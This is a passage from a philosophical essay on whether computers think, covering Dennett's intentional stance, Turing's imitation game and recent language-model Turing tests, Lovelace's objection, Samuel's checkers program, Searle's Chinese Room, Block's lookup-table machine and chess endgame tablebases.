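The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question through prediction, with chess computers as his standard example. Suppose an engine is playing White, with its king on e3 and a rook on h7, against a lone black king on e1. To predict its move from physics, an observer would have to follow electric charges through billions of transistors. Working from the program's design would be easier, but the observer would still have to carry out its search and all the arithmetic in its evaluation network by hand.

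Dennett's third method, which he called the intentional stance, predicts the engine's moves without examining its hardware or program. The observer treats the engine as an agent that knows the rules, knows where the pieces are and wants to win, then works out what such an agent should do. If a rook can give checkmate on h1, the observer predicts that the engine will move it there. The prediction takes a few seconds and holds for Stockfish, Deep Blue or any other competent program. Dennett later argued that a system has beliefs and goals if people can reliably predict its behaviour in many different situations by attributing them to it, and that there is no further fact about whether it "really" has them.

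This standard can seem too easy to meet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thermostat with dry ice held against its sensor. We naturally say that it takes the room to be colder than it is and turns on the furnace by mistake. But a thermostat can be mistaken only about the temperature, and we can predict its behaviour just as easily from its wiring.

The intentional stance can also lead to wrong predictions. In the position above, El Ajedrecista would not give checkmate, although Torres Quevedo built it for this endgame. Its second rule would make it lower the rook one rank, to h6. Someone who knew its six rules would predict this move, but an observer who assumed that the machine wanted to win and could see how to would not. Attributing the goal of winning to Stockfish works far better, because its search serves that goal even in positions that no programmer considered.

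Even with Stockfish, the prediction is often vague. In a complicated position, an observer who doesn't play as well as Stockfish can't say which move it should choose to win. The observer can predict only that the move will be good and that the engine will probably win.

Treating a program as if it had beliefs can also mislead. Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* that users have to deal with a language model through what it appears to believe and intend, because they can't follow its statistics, just as they can't follow another person's neurons. But people responded in the same way to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matched patterns in what they typed and returned canned replies. ELIZA seemed to understand them for a while, but a user who credited it with beliefs would soon have made bad predictions about what it would say. For Dennett, it matters how long and how widely such predictions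 hold, so a first impression counts for very little.

### Tools, savants and degrees of intelligence

Halpern objects that Simon's definition makes almost any useful tool intelligent. Under that definition, a tool is intelligent if it performs a moderately complex function that we would call intelligent in a person, so even a pocket calculator would qualify. Halpern thinks Simon is defending the success of artificial intelligence by "radically lowering the bar".

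Simon restricted his definition to an intelligent "(mental) act", which excludes the carving knife. This doesn't settle whether the calculator is excluded, because we would first have to know whether any of its acts are mental.

A more promising reply is that intelligence comes in degrees. Larry Hauser, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, uses this idea to answer the complaint that machines have only disconnected abilities. Savants have one remarkable skill, such as mental calculation, but serious difficulty with most other things. We don't deny that their calculation involves intelligence. Hauser suggests treating a machine's isolated abilities the same way, as genuine but piecemeal intelligence.

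The comparison with savants shows that being narrow does not rule out being intelligent. It is less helpful in showing that a narrow program has any intelligence. A savant also perceives, remembers and wants things, which gives us reasons beyond the calculation itself to believe that a mind is at work, whereas with a chess engine we have only its play to judge by.

If intelligence comes in degrees, Simon doesn't have to rank a calculator with a mathematician, which meets part of Halpern's objection. But the rest of the objection remains, because in Block's sense of the word anything with even a tiny amount of intelligence thinks. Simon's defenders can accept this and say that it only sounds absurd, as it might sound odd to say that a glacier has a speed. Otherwise they need a threshold for what counts as thinking. Hauser considers one after quoting the philosopher John Searle's joke that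 water flowing downhill "tries" to find the easiest route.

Breadth is a better threshold than the difficulty of the task, because a pocket calculator multiplies better than nearly everyone. McDermott himself thought that the essence of intelligence was the ability to react creatively to a wide variety of situations. Stockfish is closer in breadth to the calculator than to a person, however well it plays. The language models that prove theorems and write code are much broader. But a defender who adopts this threshold gives up Simon's definition, which applied to a single act.

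### The imitation game

In 1950, Turing proposed a test of broad ability. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

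Typed messages hide a player's looks and voice, so only intellectual abilities count, and the interrogator can raise any subject. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and solves a chess problem with a king and rook against a lone king, the same endgame that El Ajedrecista played. Asked for the sum of 34957 and 70764, the player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621 instead of 105721. Turing doesn't mention the mistake, but it helps the player seem human, because a player who did arithmetic quickly and perfectly would seem like a machine.

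For the same reason, Turing admitted, a man who tried to pass for a machine would fail immediately. This led him to what he called a very strong objection, that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He replied that we needn't worry about this if a machine can play the imitation game well. Passing would be enough to show that a machine thinks, but he never said that a thinking machine has to pass. A chess engine can't answer the interrogator's first question, so it can't take part and neither passes nor fails. Anyone who wants to show that Stockfish thinks has to argue from its chess, as Simon did.

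Turing's supporters say that the game only requires us to judge machines as we judge each other, by their answers. Halpern denies that we do this. He says we accept any human being as a thinker on sight, and if someone talks nonsense, we conclude that they are ill or drunk. He is probably right about our habits, but that doesn't justify them. If we followed the same habit with Block's Martians, we would have to deny that they think, however well they talked.

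Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. He was too optimistic, since according to Hauser's article, interrogators at the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, still identified the machine correctly every time in 2000.

### Language models play the game

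Language models have done much better. Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and a program for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Some of the models received little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could detect a weak program. A later experiment with 205 new participants used 15-minute games.

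*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) argued that nobody had followed Turing's instructions. The researchers set no time limit, because Turing mentioned five minutes only in his prediction. They also ran the game with a man and a woman, because Turing had made that version the standard of comparison. Interrogators identified the man and the woman correctly in 16 of 37 games, and the computer in 36 of 37.

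Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran their test in Finnish. They expected the model to do worse than in English because its training data probably contained much less Finnish. They gave the model the same description of the experiment that the human players received and asked it to write its own instructions, rather than writing a persona for it.

| Test | Program | Time limit | Interrogators who took the program for the person |
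|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| | LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| | GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| | ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | none | 3% (1 of 37) |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | none | 44% (16 of 36, with 3 undecided) |

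Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier successes. The later results make this less likely, since GPT-5 passed at 15 minutes and the Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and it was instructed to write formally and in no more than two sentences, which probably made it harder to pass for a student.

The Finnish result is weaker than it looks, because 36 verdicts are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for the judges. The result for GPT-4.5 is harder to dismiss. Interrogators chose it over the real person in nearly three games out of four, when guessing would have led them to choose it in about half.

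### What passing shows

Turing expected interrogators to ask about poetry, arithmetic and chess. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of conversations and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most accurate interrogators often judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something that any AI should know. A model that can solve Putnam problems therefore has to hide that ability to do well in the test. Some people judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly measuring "humanlikeness".

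The effect of the persona also suggests that passing the test isn't the same as thinking. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing the network, and a paragraph of instructions about slang could hardly make a system start thinking. Turing's defenders can reply that the model was thinking in both conditions but failed to show it in one, since failing the test doesn't prove that a system isn't thinking. But then they need some other reason to believe that it was thinking, and the obvious candidate is its work on proofs and programs.

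Rapaport distinguishes credulous judges, who have a friendly conversation with a program and take it to be intelligent because nothing seems wrong, from incredulous judges, who are experts probing for particular abilities. He holds that language models have passed the test with credulous judges but not with incredulous ones. He compares the test to a cooking competition, where the verdict depends on the judges' tastes as well as on the dish. Passing shows how people respond to a program, which he thinks matters more in practice than what intelligence "really is", because people tend to trust a program they take to be intelligent.

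Rapaport's incredulous judge has a long list of requirements, including making plans, remembering earlier conversations, revising beliefs and caring about truth. Rapaport concedes that parts of the list may already be out of date because models improve so quickly, and some are. For example, he found no evidence that models could make plans and carry them out, but coding agents now do this for hours at a time.

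Other items on the list concern how a system produces its output. Rapaport maintains that a judge should consider only what a system produces, not how. Yet he discounts language models' apparent inferences because they don't come from a "reasoning module", and their answers because they don't rest on a model of the world. A judge who sees only the answers could not know either of these things.

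## The view that the programs are tools carrying out human thought

Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that chess engines, theorem provers and code generators do not think, just as a pocket calculator does not think when it adds up a bill, however reliable its answers are. In their view, people do the thinking when they design a program or interpret its output, and the program only carries this thinking out. They accept that programs may one day match people at almost any task, but deny that this would make the programs thinkers.

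People who hold this view give different reasons for it. Mark Halpern argues that whatever intelligence a program shows came from the people who wrote it. David Gelernter argues that a machine that cares about nothing cannot have a mind. John Searle argues that the symbols a computer handles mean nothing to it. A program might produce original ideas or care about something without doing both, so each argument needs its own reply.

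### Whether a program can originate anything

In her 1843 notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine, Ada Lovelace warned readers not to exaggerate its powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any new truth, so its role was to help people use what they already knew.

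Halpern opened a 2020 essay in The American Scholar with this passage, which he considers the last word on the subject. He finds two claims in it. The first is that a computer can do only what we know how to instruct it to do, so it isn't thinking. The second is that it can do everything we know how to instruct it to do, which is why it keeps achieving things that look like thought. Each achievement means that people have found another algorithm, a finite procedure whose steps anyone of ordinary ability can carry out. The computer makes long algorithms quick and cheap to run. Halpern thinks that inferring intelligence from the results is like inferring that there is an orchestra inside a CD player.

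In his best illustration, from the earlier essay in The New Atlantis, someone has just compiled the first table of sines, and only one copy exists. A man who knows no mathematics secretly owns it and sells sine values. His customers get instant, correct answers and take him for a brilliant mathematician. Real mathematical thinking went into those answers, but the person who compiled the table did it before the first customer arrived. Halpern concludes that machine intelligence is "really in the past", and that a computer delivers only the "flash-frozen product of thinking".

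The story fits a lookup table exactly, but it is less apt for a program that works out its answers. Suppose the man has no table, only a formula for the approximate sine of a small angle x, measured in radians:

sin x ≈ x − x<sup>3</sup>/6 + x<sup>5</sup>/120

A customer asks a man for the sine of 0.5. The man calculates 0.5 − 0.02083 + 0.00026 and sells the customer the answer, 0.47943, which is correct to five decimal places. Earlier mathematicians devised the method he used, but perhaps nobody had worked out this value before. If arithmetic counts as thinking when a person does it, some of the thinking happened after the customer asked.

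A chess engine is more like this second seller. Shannon and his successors devised the search, but no programmer chose the bishop move that Deep Blue played in its second game against Kasparov. Halpern could answer that following a procedure is rote work, whoever or whatever does it. The dispute would then be about whether carrying out a procedure can be thinking, and knowing who devised the procedure does not settle that.

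### Turing's answer to Lovelace

Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence that a machine could think for itself, but her lack of evidence didn't show that no machine could. The Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If some digital computer can originate something, a suitably programmed Analytical Engine could have too.

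Other critics said a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He added that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out everything that followed from his instructions.

Halpern complains that Turing made too much of the missing word "only" in Lovelace's sentence when he knew that she meant it. The complaint is fair, but Turing's argument doesn't depend on the word. Halpern also dismisses surprise as evidence of thought, and he is right that it isn't proof, since a faulty kettle can surprise its owner. Turing's narrower point was that people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a set of rules also knows all their consequences. For example, a beginner can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but nobody knows whether White can force a win.

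On the strongest reading of Lovelace's remark, a machine can only help us with what we already know. Theorem provers count against this. Burck (1964) reports in *Will the computer outwit man?* that the Logic Theorist found at least one proof that was shorter and more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's own. Nobody knew a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge found one with Claude. Halpern can still make the weaker claim that people supplied the methods behind these results, though programs that learn make even this harder to defend.

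### A program that learned to beat its author

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent years on a program that learned to play draughts (checkers). Samuel wrote in 1959 that the program chose its moves by Shannon's method for chess. Shannon had guessed some of the weights in his formula, but Samuel wanted his program to find them. He gave it 38 features of a position that might matter, without specifying how much each one counted or whether it was good or bad. The formula used 16 features at a time, and the program kept the other 22 in reserve.

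The program trained by playing against itself. One side, Alpha, changed its formula during the game, while the other, Beta, kept the same one. At each turn Alpha compared its earlier score for a position with the score from searching further ahead. If the earlier score was 2 and the later search gave 5, the first estimate was probably too low, so Alpha gave more weight to the features that had raised it and less to those that had lowered it. From time to time Alpha replaced the least useful feature with one from the reserve. When Alpha won, Beta could adopt its formula, and Alpha then had to improve on that.

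Alpha, Arthur Samuel's checkers program, played extremely badly at the start of a first series of 28 games. During games 15 to 21, fairly good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. Samuel reported that a program needed only 8 to 10 hours of machine time to learn to play better than the person who wrote it. But in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he admitted that an improved version still couldn't outplay the masters. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program a milestone that fell short of the claims made for it.

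Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought such programs refuted the popular saying that a machine can only put out what someone has put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he wrote that they showed unquestionable originality, both in their tactics and in how they weighted their strategy.

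Samuel replied in the same journal four months later and took Lovelace's side. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions the machine seemed to have were the programmer's own or were derived from them by rules the programmer had specified.

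Samuel knew the program better than anyone, and in one sense nothing came out of it that he had not put in, because its final weights followed from his rules and the games it played. But he had not put in the knowledge of draughts that the weights contained, because he didn't have it, and he lost to the program. He still contributed a lot by choosing the features, and he found no satisfactory way for the program to invent new ones. AlphaZero, which learned chess decades later from the rules alone, is therefore a harder case for Halpern.

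Samuel also expected people to stay ahead of their machines. According to Burck, he thought a machine could do nothing until someone had shown it how, so people would have to understand more and more to instruct it. Turing had instead expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about what was happening inside it. Turing was right about this, since the developers of Stockfish and Claude trained networks to do things that no one could have written down as instructions.

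Halpern answers that researchers will eventually find out what such networks are doing, and that people will then see them as ordinary software. A network that recognises cats might be relying on one pixel in the corner of each picture. That would be a good reason to deny that this particular network knows anything about cats. But a full explanation does not always discredit what it explains, as McDermott pointed out about the brain.

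### Whether people are different

Burck also reports a more general reply from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer. Genes program us at birth, and what we do afterwards depends on what we experience and how we use it. If work doesn't count as thinking when its methods came from outside, most human work doesn't count either.

Samuel anticipated this, writing that anyone who disagreed with him had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. He was therefore relying on people having a freedom that machines lack. Larry Hauser replies in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that our bodies may be deterministic systems too. If they are, and we are still free, then freedom is compatible with determinism, and a computer might also be free.

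Halpern assumes that a program cannot be thinking if its abilities came from other people's thought. He must either give up this premise or explain why programming disqualifies a machine when schooling doesn't disqualify a person. He could say that a pupil comes to understand what the teacher knows, but then the test is whether the program understands, rather than where its abilities came from. His opponents must give up the premise that a new or surprising result proves thought, because simple arithmetic can produce one.

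Halpern is more convincing about responsibility. If a military robot kills someone, he blames the designer or the commander who sent it, never the robot, even if nobody could have foreseen what it would do. One can agree with him and still think the robot made a decision. A dog's owner is responsible when the dog bites a visitor, even though the owner did not choose whom it would bite.

### Whether thinking needs caring

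In a 1997 essay for TIME, written while the match between Deep Blue and Kasparov was still tied, Gelernter argued that Deep Blue had shown that chess can be played without a mind. He acknowledged that people can't play chess without thinking, which makes it tempting to conclude that a computer that plays superbly must be thinking too. But people also need their minds to do arithmetic, and when a calculator does it, we conclude that arithmetic doesn't require a mind, not that the calculator has one.

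This is a serious objection to Simon's definition, because a task that people can do only by thinking might also be done in a way that involves no thought. But it does not show that Deep Blue had no mind. We were already sure that calculators don't have minds, so we concluded that arithmetic doesn't require one. Someone who is unsure about Deep Blue could conclude from its victories either that chess doesn't require a mind or that Deep Blue had a little of one.

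Gelernter therefore needs another reason, which is that Deep Blue "wants nothing, fears nothing, enjoys nothing, needs nothing and cares about nothing". It plays chess for the same reason that a toaster toasts, because people designed it to. He also accuses his colleagues of confusing thought with problem-solving. People are also thinking when they gaze out of a window or dream, and one memory often leads to another because the same emotion links them. So he believes that no computer can achieve artificial thought without artificial emotion.

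The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said something similar in 1949. In a passage that Turing quotes, he refused to call a machine the equal of a brain until it could write a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, we could be sure that a machine thinks only by being that machine, and that the same would be true of other people. This reply might support the case for a machine that could discuss its sonnet as a poet would. But Deep Blue gave no sign of enjoying or fearing anything, so we can deny that it had feelings without doubting that other people have them.

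A better reply is that Deep Blue felt nothing but may still have been thinking. Hauser suggests that computers may be "dispassionate thinkers". People have traditionally regarded passion as an enemy of rational thought, and some Christian thinkers may have supposed that God and the angels think without having sensations. Gelernter is right that human thought includes daydreams, but that doesn't mean all thinking requires emotion. A bored person who works out a chess problem without caring about the solution is still thinking.

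Gelernter could answer that even a bored solver must want something, if only to be finished, or they would never have started. This is probably true of people. But it means that wanting starts the thinking and isn't part of it, and a user can do the same for a chess engine by running the program.

### Goals without wants

Samuel's checkers program suggests that a program can work out how to win without wanting to win. Its goal depended largely on a plus or minus sign. Normally, having more pieces than the opponent raised a position's score. Samuel noted that reversing this sign would make the program play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and that it would get better at this with learning. Both versions choose moves that serve the goal and adjust them to the opponent's replies, but it is hard to believe that changing a sign gives the program a new desire.

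The psychologist Steven Pinker credits Wiener with explaining purposes and goals in terms of feedback and control. A system has a goal in this sense if it registers how far it is from some state and acts to close the gap. Turing explained reward and punishment similarly, as signals that make a machine more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. He pointed out that these definitions do not depend on the machine having feelings.

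Samuel would say that the goal belongs to the programmer, who chose the sign. But evolution gave people many of their goals, and people are still the ones who pursue them. The main weakness of this account is that even a thermostat has a goal by its standard. It shows only that a system can direct its choices towards an end without wanting anything, not that the system is thinking.

Gelernter's argument therefore depends on the premise that nothing can think unless something matters to it. Without that premise, Deep Blue could have been as indifferent as he says and still have been thinking about its moves. Anyone who rejects the premise would also need evidence besides those moves before saying that Deep Blue wanted to win as Kasparov did.

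### The Chinese Room

Searle's argument would apply even to a program that had some kind of feelings, if it had them only because it ran the right software. He first published the argument in 1980 and retells it in *Can Computers Think?*. He imagines someone who knows no Chinese locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. One rule might be to take a certain squiggle from the first basket and put it beside another from the second. People outside pass in more symbols, and the person uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back.

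The person doesn't know that the symbols coming in are questions and the ones going out are answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Answering a question in English about their age would be different, because they would know what the words meant.

Searle says a computer running the same program has nothing that the person in the room lacks. His argument can be set out in four steps:

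1. A computer program consists entirely of formal rules for handling symbols, or syntax.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics, because thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore, running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

Faster computers and longer programs make no difference to Searle's four-step argument. He accepts that a machine can think, since he regards the brain as one, but denies that anything can think merely because it runs a program. He also remarks that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, but the argument does not depend on that comparison.

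### The Chess Room

Searle applied the argument to Deep Blue in 1999, when he reviewed a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books. He imagined a man in a room who doesn't know how to play chess and receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions. The man looks up which symbols to pass back in a book of instructions. If the instructions are good enough, he wins, and people outside the room wrongly conclude that he understands chess.

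According to Searle, Deep Blue understood no more than this man. Its symbols could just as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. It wasn't even thinking about numbers, because it had no way of knowing that its symbols stood for them. Kasparov was looking at a board and trying to find a move. His real opponents were the engineers and programmers. Searle doesn't mind if people call a chess machine more intelligent than Kasparov, provided they mean only that it gets better results.

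The Chess Room is less persuasive than the Chinese Room, because chess pieces don't refer to anything outside the game. To understand the Chinese word for "hamburger", a person has to know which things it applies to. A bishop is defined by how it moves, so a button can replace a lost one. If Deep Blue's symbols stood for dance steps, the steps would have to obey the rules of chess, and the dancers would in effect be playing chess. Someone who knew which arrangements could follow which, and how to force the ones that end the game, would arguably understand chess even without knowing its name.

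Searle's man doesn't know even this much, but he only looks up what to do, while Deep Blue compared the consequences of its moves. If he carried out Deep Blue's program by hand, his notes would contain the comparisons. Searle could reply that the man might still see only marks on paper. He probably would if the book were in machine code, but the reply is again about what the man understands, which may not be the right question.

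Halpern goes further than Searle and says in The American Scholar that a computer "does not play chess at all". Chess developed as a test of human abilities, such as concentrating, remembering, sitting still for hours and recognising that a position resembles an earlier one. Deep Blue avoided most of this by analysing every position from scratch at enormous speed. Searle similarly compares Deep Blue to a steel robot that no human could tackle in a game of American football.

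Both are right that Deep Blue's victory was not the same achievement as a human champion's, but this is a poor reason to deny that it was playing chess. A person who never tired and had perfect memory and endless patience would still be playing chess under the rules. Even Gelernter, who thought it absurd to credit Deep Blue with a mind, said it played better chess than any machine before it.

### Whether the whole room understands

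The best-known answer to Searle is the systems reply. The person in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system, which includes the person, the rule book and the symbols, may understand it. No single part of a brain understands Chinese either. Hauser argues that the person's lack of understanding is irrelevant because the person was never the one supposed to understand.

Searle answers that the system understands no more than the man does, because neither has any way to get from the symbols to their meanings. In his 1980 paper he also imagines the man memorising the rules and doing all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still understands no Chinese.

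Some of Searle's critics reply that there would then be two points of view in one head. Halpern quotes Douglas Hofstadter, who distinguished the rule-follower's view from that of the simulated Chinese speaker. Halpern jokingly asks why we shouldn't add the whole Latvian army as well. He has a point, because the only evidence for the simulated speaker is the answers, and Searle's critics need a reason to think that answers are enough.

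Halpern's more careful objection is that we don't already know that the room thinks, as we do with the brain. Since we know that the brain is the organ of thought, we can conclude that the whole brain thinks if no part of it thinks alone. He is willing to say that the system understands if it includes everyone whose knowledge went into the rule book, back to the Babylonians, but he doubts that this will please enthusiasts for artificial intelligence.

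Searle is right that the comparison with the brain doesn't prove that the room understands. But he set out to prove that the room doesn't understand, and showing that one part of it doesn't understand is not enough. His answer to the systems reply assumes that no arrangement of symbols and rules could produce meaning, which is the third step of his argument.

Other critics suggest putting the program in a robot, so that cameras and arms connect its symbols to the world. Searle replies by imagining himself shuffling symbols inside the robot's skull. When the robot picks up a hamburger, a symbol arrives, but he doesn't know what caused it and so can't tell what it means. His reply again shows only that the person inside doesn't understand.

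Searle did not think neural networks would escape his argument, because a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a network can. In principle, a person could do a language model's arithmetic by hand and produce good Chinese without knowing any. His argument therefore applies to Claude as directly as to the programs of 1980. Halpern's version applies less well to language models. He wrote that the room's answers could be only as good as the understanding of whoever compiled its Chinese lexicon, but nobody compiled the numbers in a language model. He could credit the people who wrote the text it learned from, though they never saw most of the questions it answers.

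Anyone who thinks that a computer can understand just by running the right program has to reject Searle's third premise, that syntax alone never produces meaning. They must explain how a sufficiently rich organisation of symbols can be about something, and they can't do this by pointing to fluent answers, which Searle already grants. If they say that a robot's connections to the world supply the meaning, they have given up the claim that the program is enough by itself. Searle has to give up the premise that the whole system can't understand anything the person in the room doesn't. He can still maintain his third premise, but he needs an argument for it that doesn't rely on what the person in the room knows.

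## The view that the inner process decides

Searle denies that running any program could be enough to make a machine think. Ned Block accepts that some programs could make a machine think, but he denies that behaving intelligently is enough. He imagines a machine that talks as well as any person, and he thinks nobody who knew how it worked would call it intelligent.

### A stored reply to every conversation

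Block begins by strengthening the view he wants to refute. Turing's test relies on human judges, who may be too gullible or too suspicious. Block therefore removes the judge and takes the view to be that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. A paralysed person has this capacity, and so does a clever person pretending to be stupid, though neither would pass the test. It is also hard to see how anything unintelligent could fake it. Block then describes a machine that has the capacity:

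1. Two people can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words. The number of possible hour-long conversations is therefore finite, though enormous.
2. In some of these conversations, everything the second speaker types is a reasonable thing to say at that point. A large team of programmers lists them all, perhaps writing the second speaker's part as Block's Aunt Bertha would speak it.
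3. An interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It goes on like this until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to everything because its programmers prepared every reply in advance. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer had already thought of that pun for that very conversation. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

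Halpern's example of the seller of sine values supports a similar conclusion, but Block's is narrower. He doesn't think a machine's intelligence always belongs to its programmers. If they gave it general methods of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents did a lot to produce it. He adds in a footnote that his talking machine would be no more intelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, without programmers. He considers it unintelligent because it only matches and retrieves.

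Block argues that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows a performance to mislead us about the performer. Some readers will feel that he is simply giving "intelligent" a new meaning, so he uses the example of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game, a trick he found in a comic book. He seems brilliant until people learn his method, and then they stop giving him credit for the moves.

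A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects that the machine's use of language, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. One could develop this objection by asking the machine about this morning's news, which no programmer could have foreseen. Block answers that an intelligent person may not know the news, so the programmers could write the machine's answers as those of a castaway. The objection works only if the machine is bound to answer some question badly, and Block has designed it so that no such question can come up during the hour-long test.

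### Why nobody could build it

The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then:

(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup>

The programmers could save space by storing a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say. The number of possible conversations would then depend only on the interrogator's 50 sentences, but it would still be 10<sup>750</sup>, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

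Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor.

The calculation does help defenders of performance in another way. No real machine could keep up an open conversation for an hour by lookup alone, so doing it well is evidence of some other process. Block can accept this, because evidence of intelligence need not be intelligence itself. But he also warns that real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might get by with a much smaller table and some of ELIZA's tricks.

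### Endgame tablebases

Chess has tables of this kind, called endgame tablebases, which store the correct result of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, counting kings and pawns. Programs generate them by working backwards from checkmate, as Lichess' *Op1* explains.

Suppose White has a king on g3 and a rook on a1, and Black has only a king on g1. Black is in check and has no escape, so the program marks this position as lost for Black. It then takes back White's last move, putting the rook on a2, and marks the new position as a win for White in one move. Next it takes back Black's previous move. If the black king came from h1, going to g1 was its only legal move, so the position with the king on h1 is also lost. If the king came from f1, it could have gone to e1 instead, so the program leaves that position unmarked until it has worked out the result of moving to e1.

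The program repeats two steps. It marks a position as a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. When a pass through the positions marks no new ones, those still unmarked are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program needs the tables for those positions first.

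| Tablebase | Legal positions | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| All positions with seven pieces | 4.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | over 18 terabytes |
| Part of the eight-piece set | 5.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> | about 69 terabytes |
| All positions with eight pieces (not yet built) | 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1,500 to 2,000 terabytes (estimate) |

revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, credits Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man with the first free seven-piece set. An earlier set from 2012 had taken up about 140 terabytes, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. The partial eight-piece set covers positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote unless there is a capture first. These are only 1.3 per cent of the legal positions with eight pieces, but they include about half of those that come up in real games.

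De Man has since written a program that could build the rest. In May 2026, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, he reported finishing the first two of the 2,520 tables needed, including one for a king and six knights against a lone king. He also gave the storage estimate above and doubted that anyone would complete the set soon, if ever.

In the positions it covers, a tablebase plays better than any person. In the ninth game of their 1984 world championship match, Karpov and Kasparov reached an ending in which Black had only one drawing move, bishop to h1. Lichess reports that it took about thirty years to establish this convincingly. The tablebase now gives the move at once, and an observer who saw only the move might well think it took a lot of thought.

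### Whether the builder does more than the table

A computer that plays from a tablebase still searches one move deep. The table gives results for positions, so the computer generates each legal move, looks up the position it leads to and chooses the move with the best result. It compares the results without working any of them out.

The program that builds the table works out its entries. Before it marks a position as lost, it has to establish that every possible move fails, as a player does when checking whether a sacrifice really wins. If thinking means working out what to do or believe from what one represents, the program has some claim to be thinking about these positions, unlike the finished table.

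The claim is modest because the builder runs the same two tests on every position and never has to choose which ones deserve attention. It treats six knights against a lone king the same way as an ending that players reach every day. A person who worked like this would be thinking only in the sense that a clerk does when adding up figures. Still, the builder and the table could select exactly the same moves, which makes them a real version of the search program and Shannon's dictionary.

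### Seeing the position and counting through moves

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that chess programs lacked the most important part of a master's thinking. His evidence included a player who, thinking aloud during a game, noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended and only then began to work through particular moves. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, calls the first activity "zeroing in" and the second "counting out", which in his view was all the programs could do.

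Dreyfus argued that a chess master sees the board as an organised pattern. In his account, even pieces the master isn't attending to make one area look promising or dangerous before any calculation begins. Dreyfus compared this to looking at a familiar house, whose front seems to have depth because we are dimly aware of the rooms behind it.

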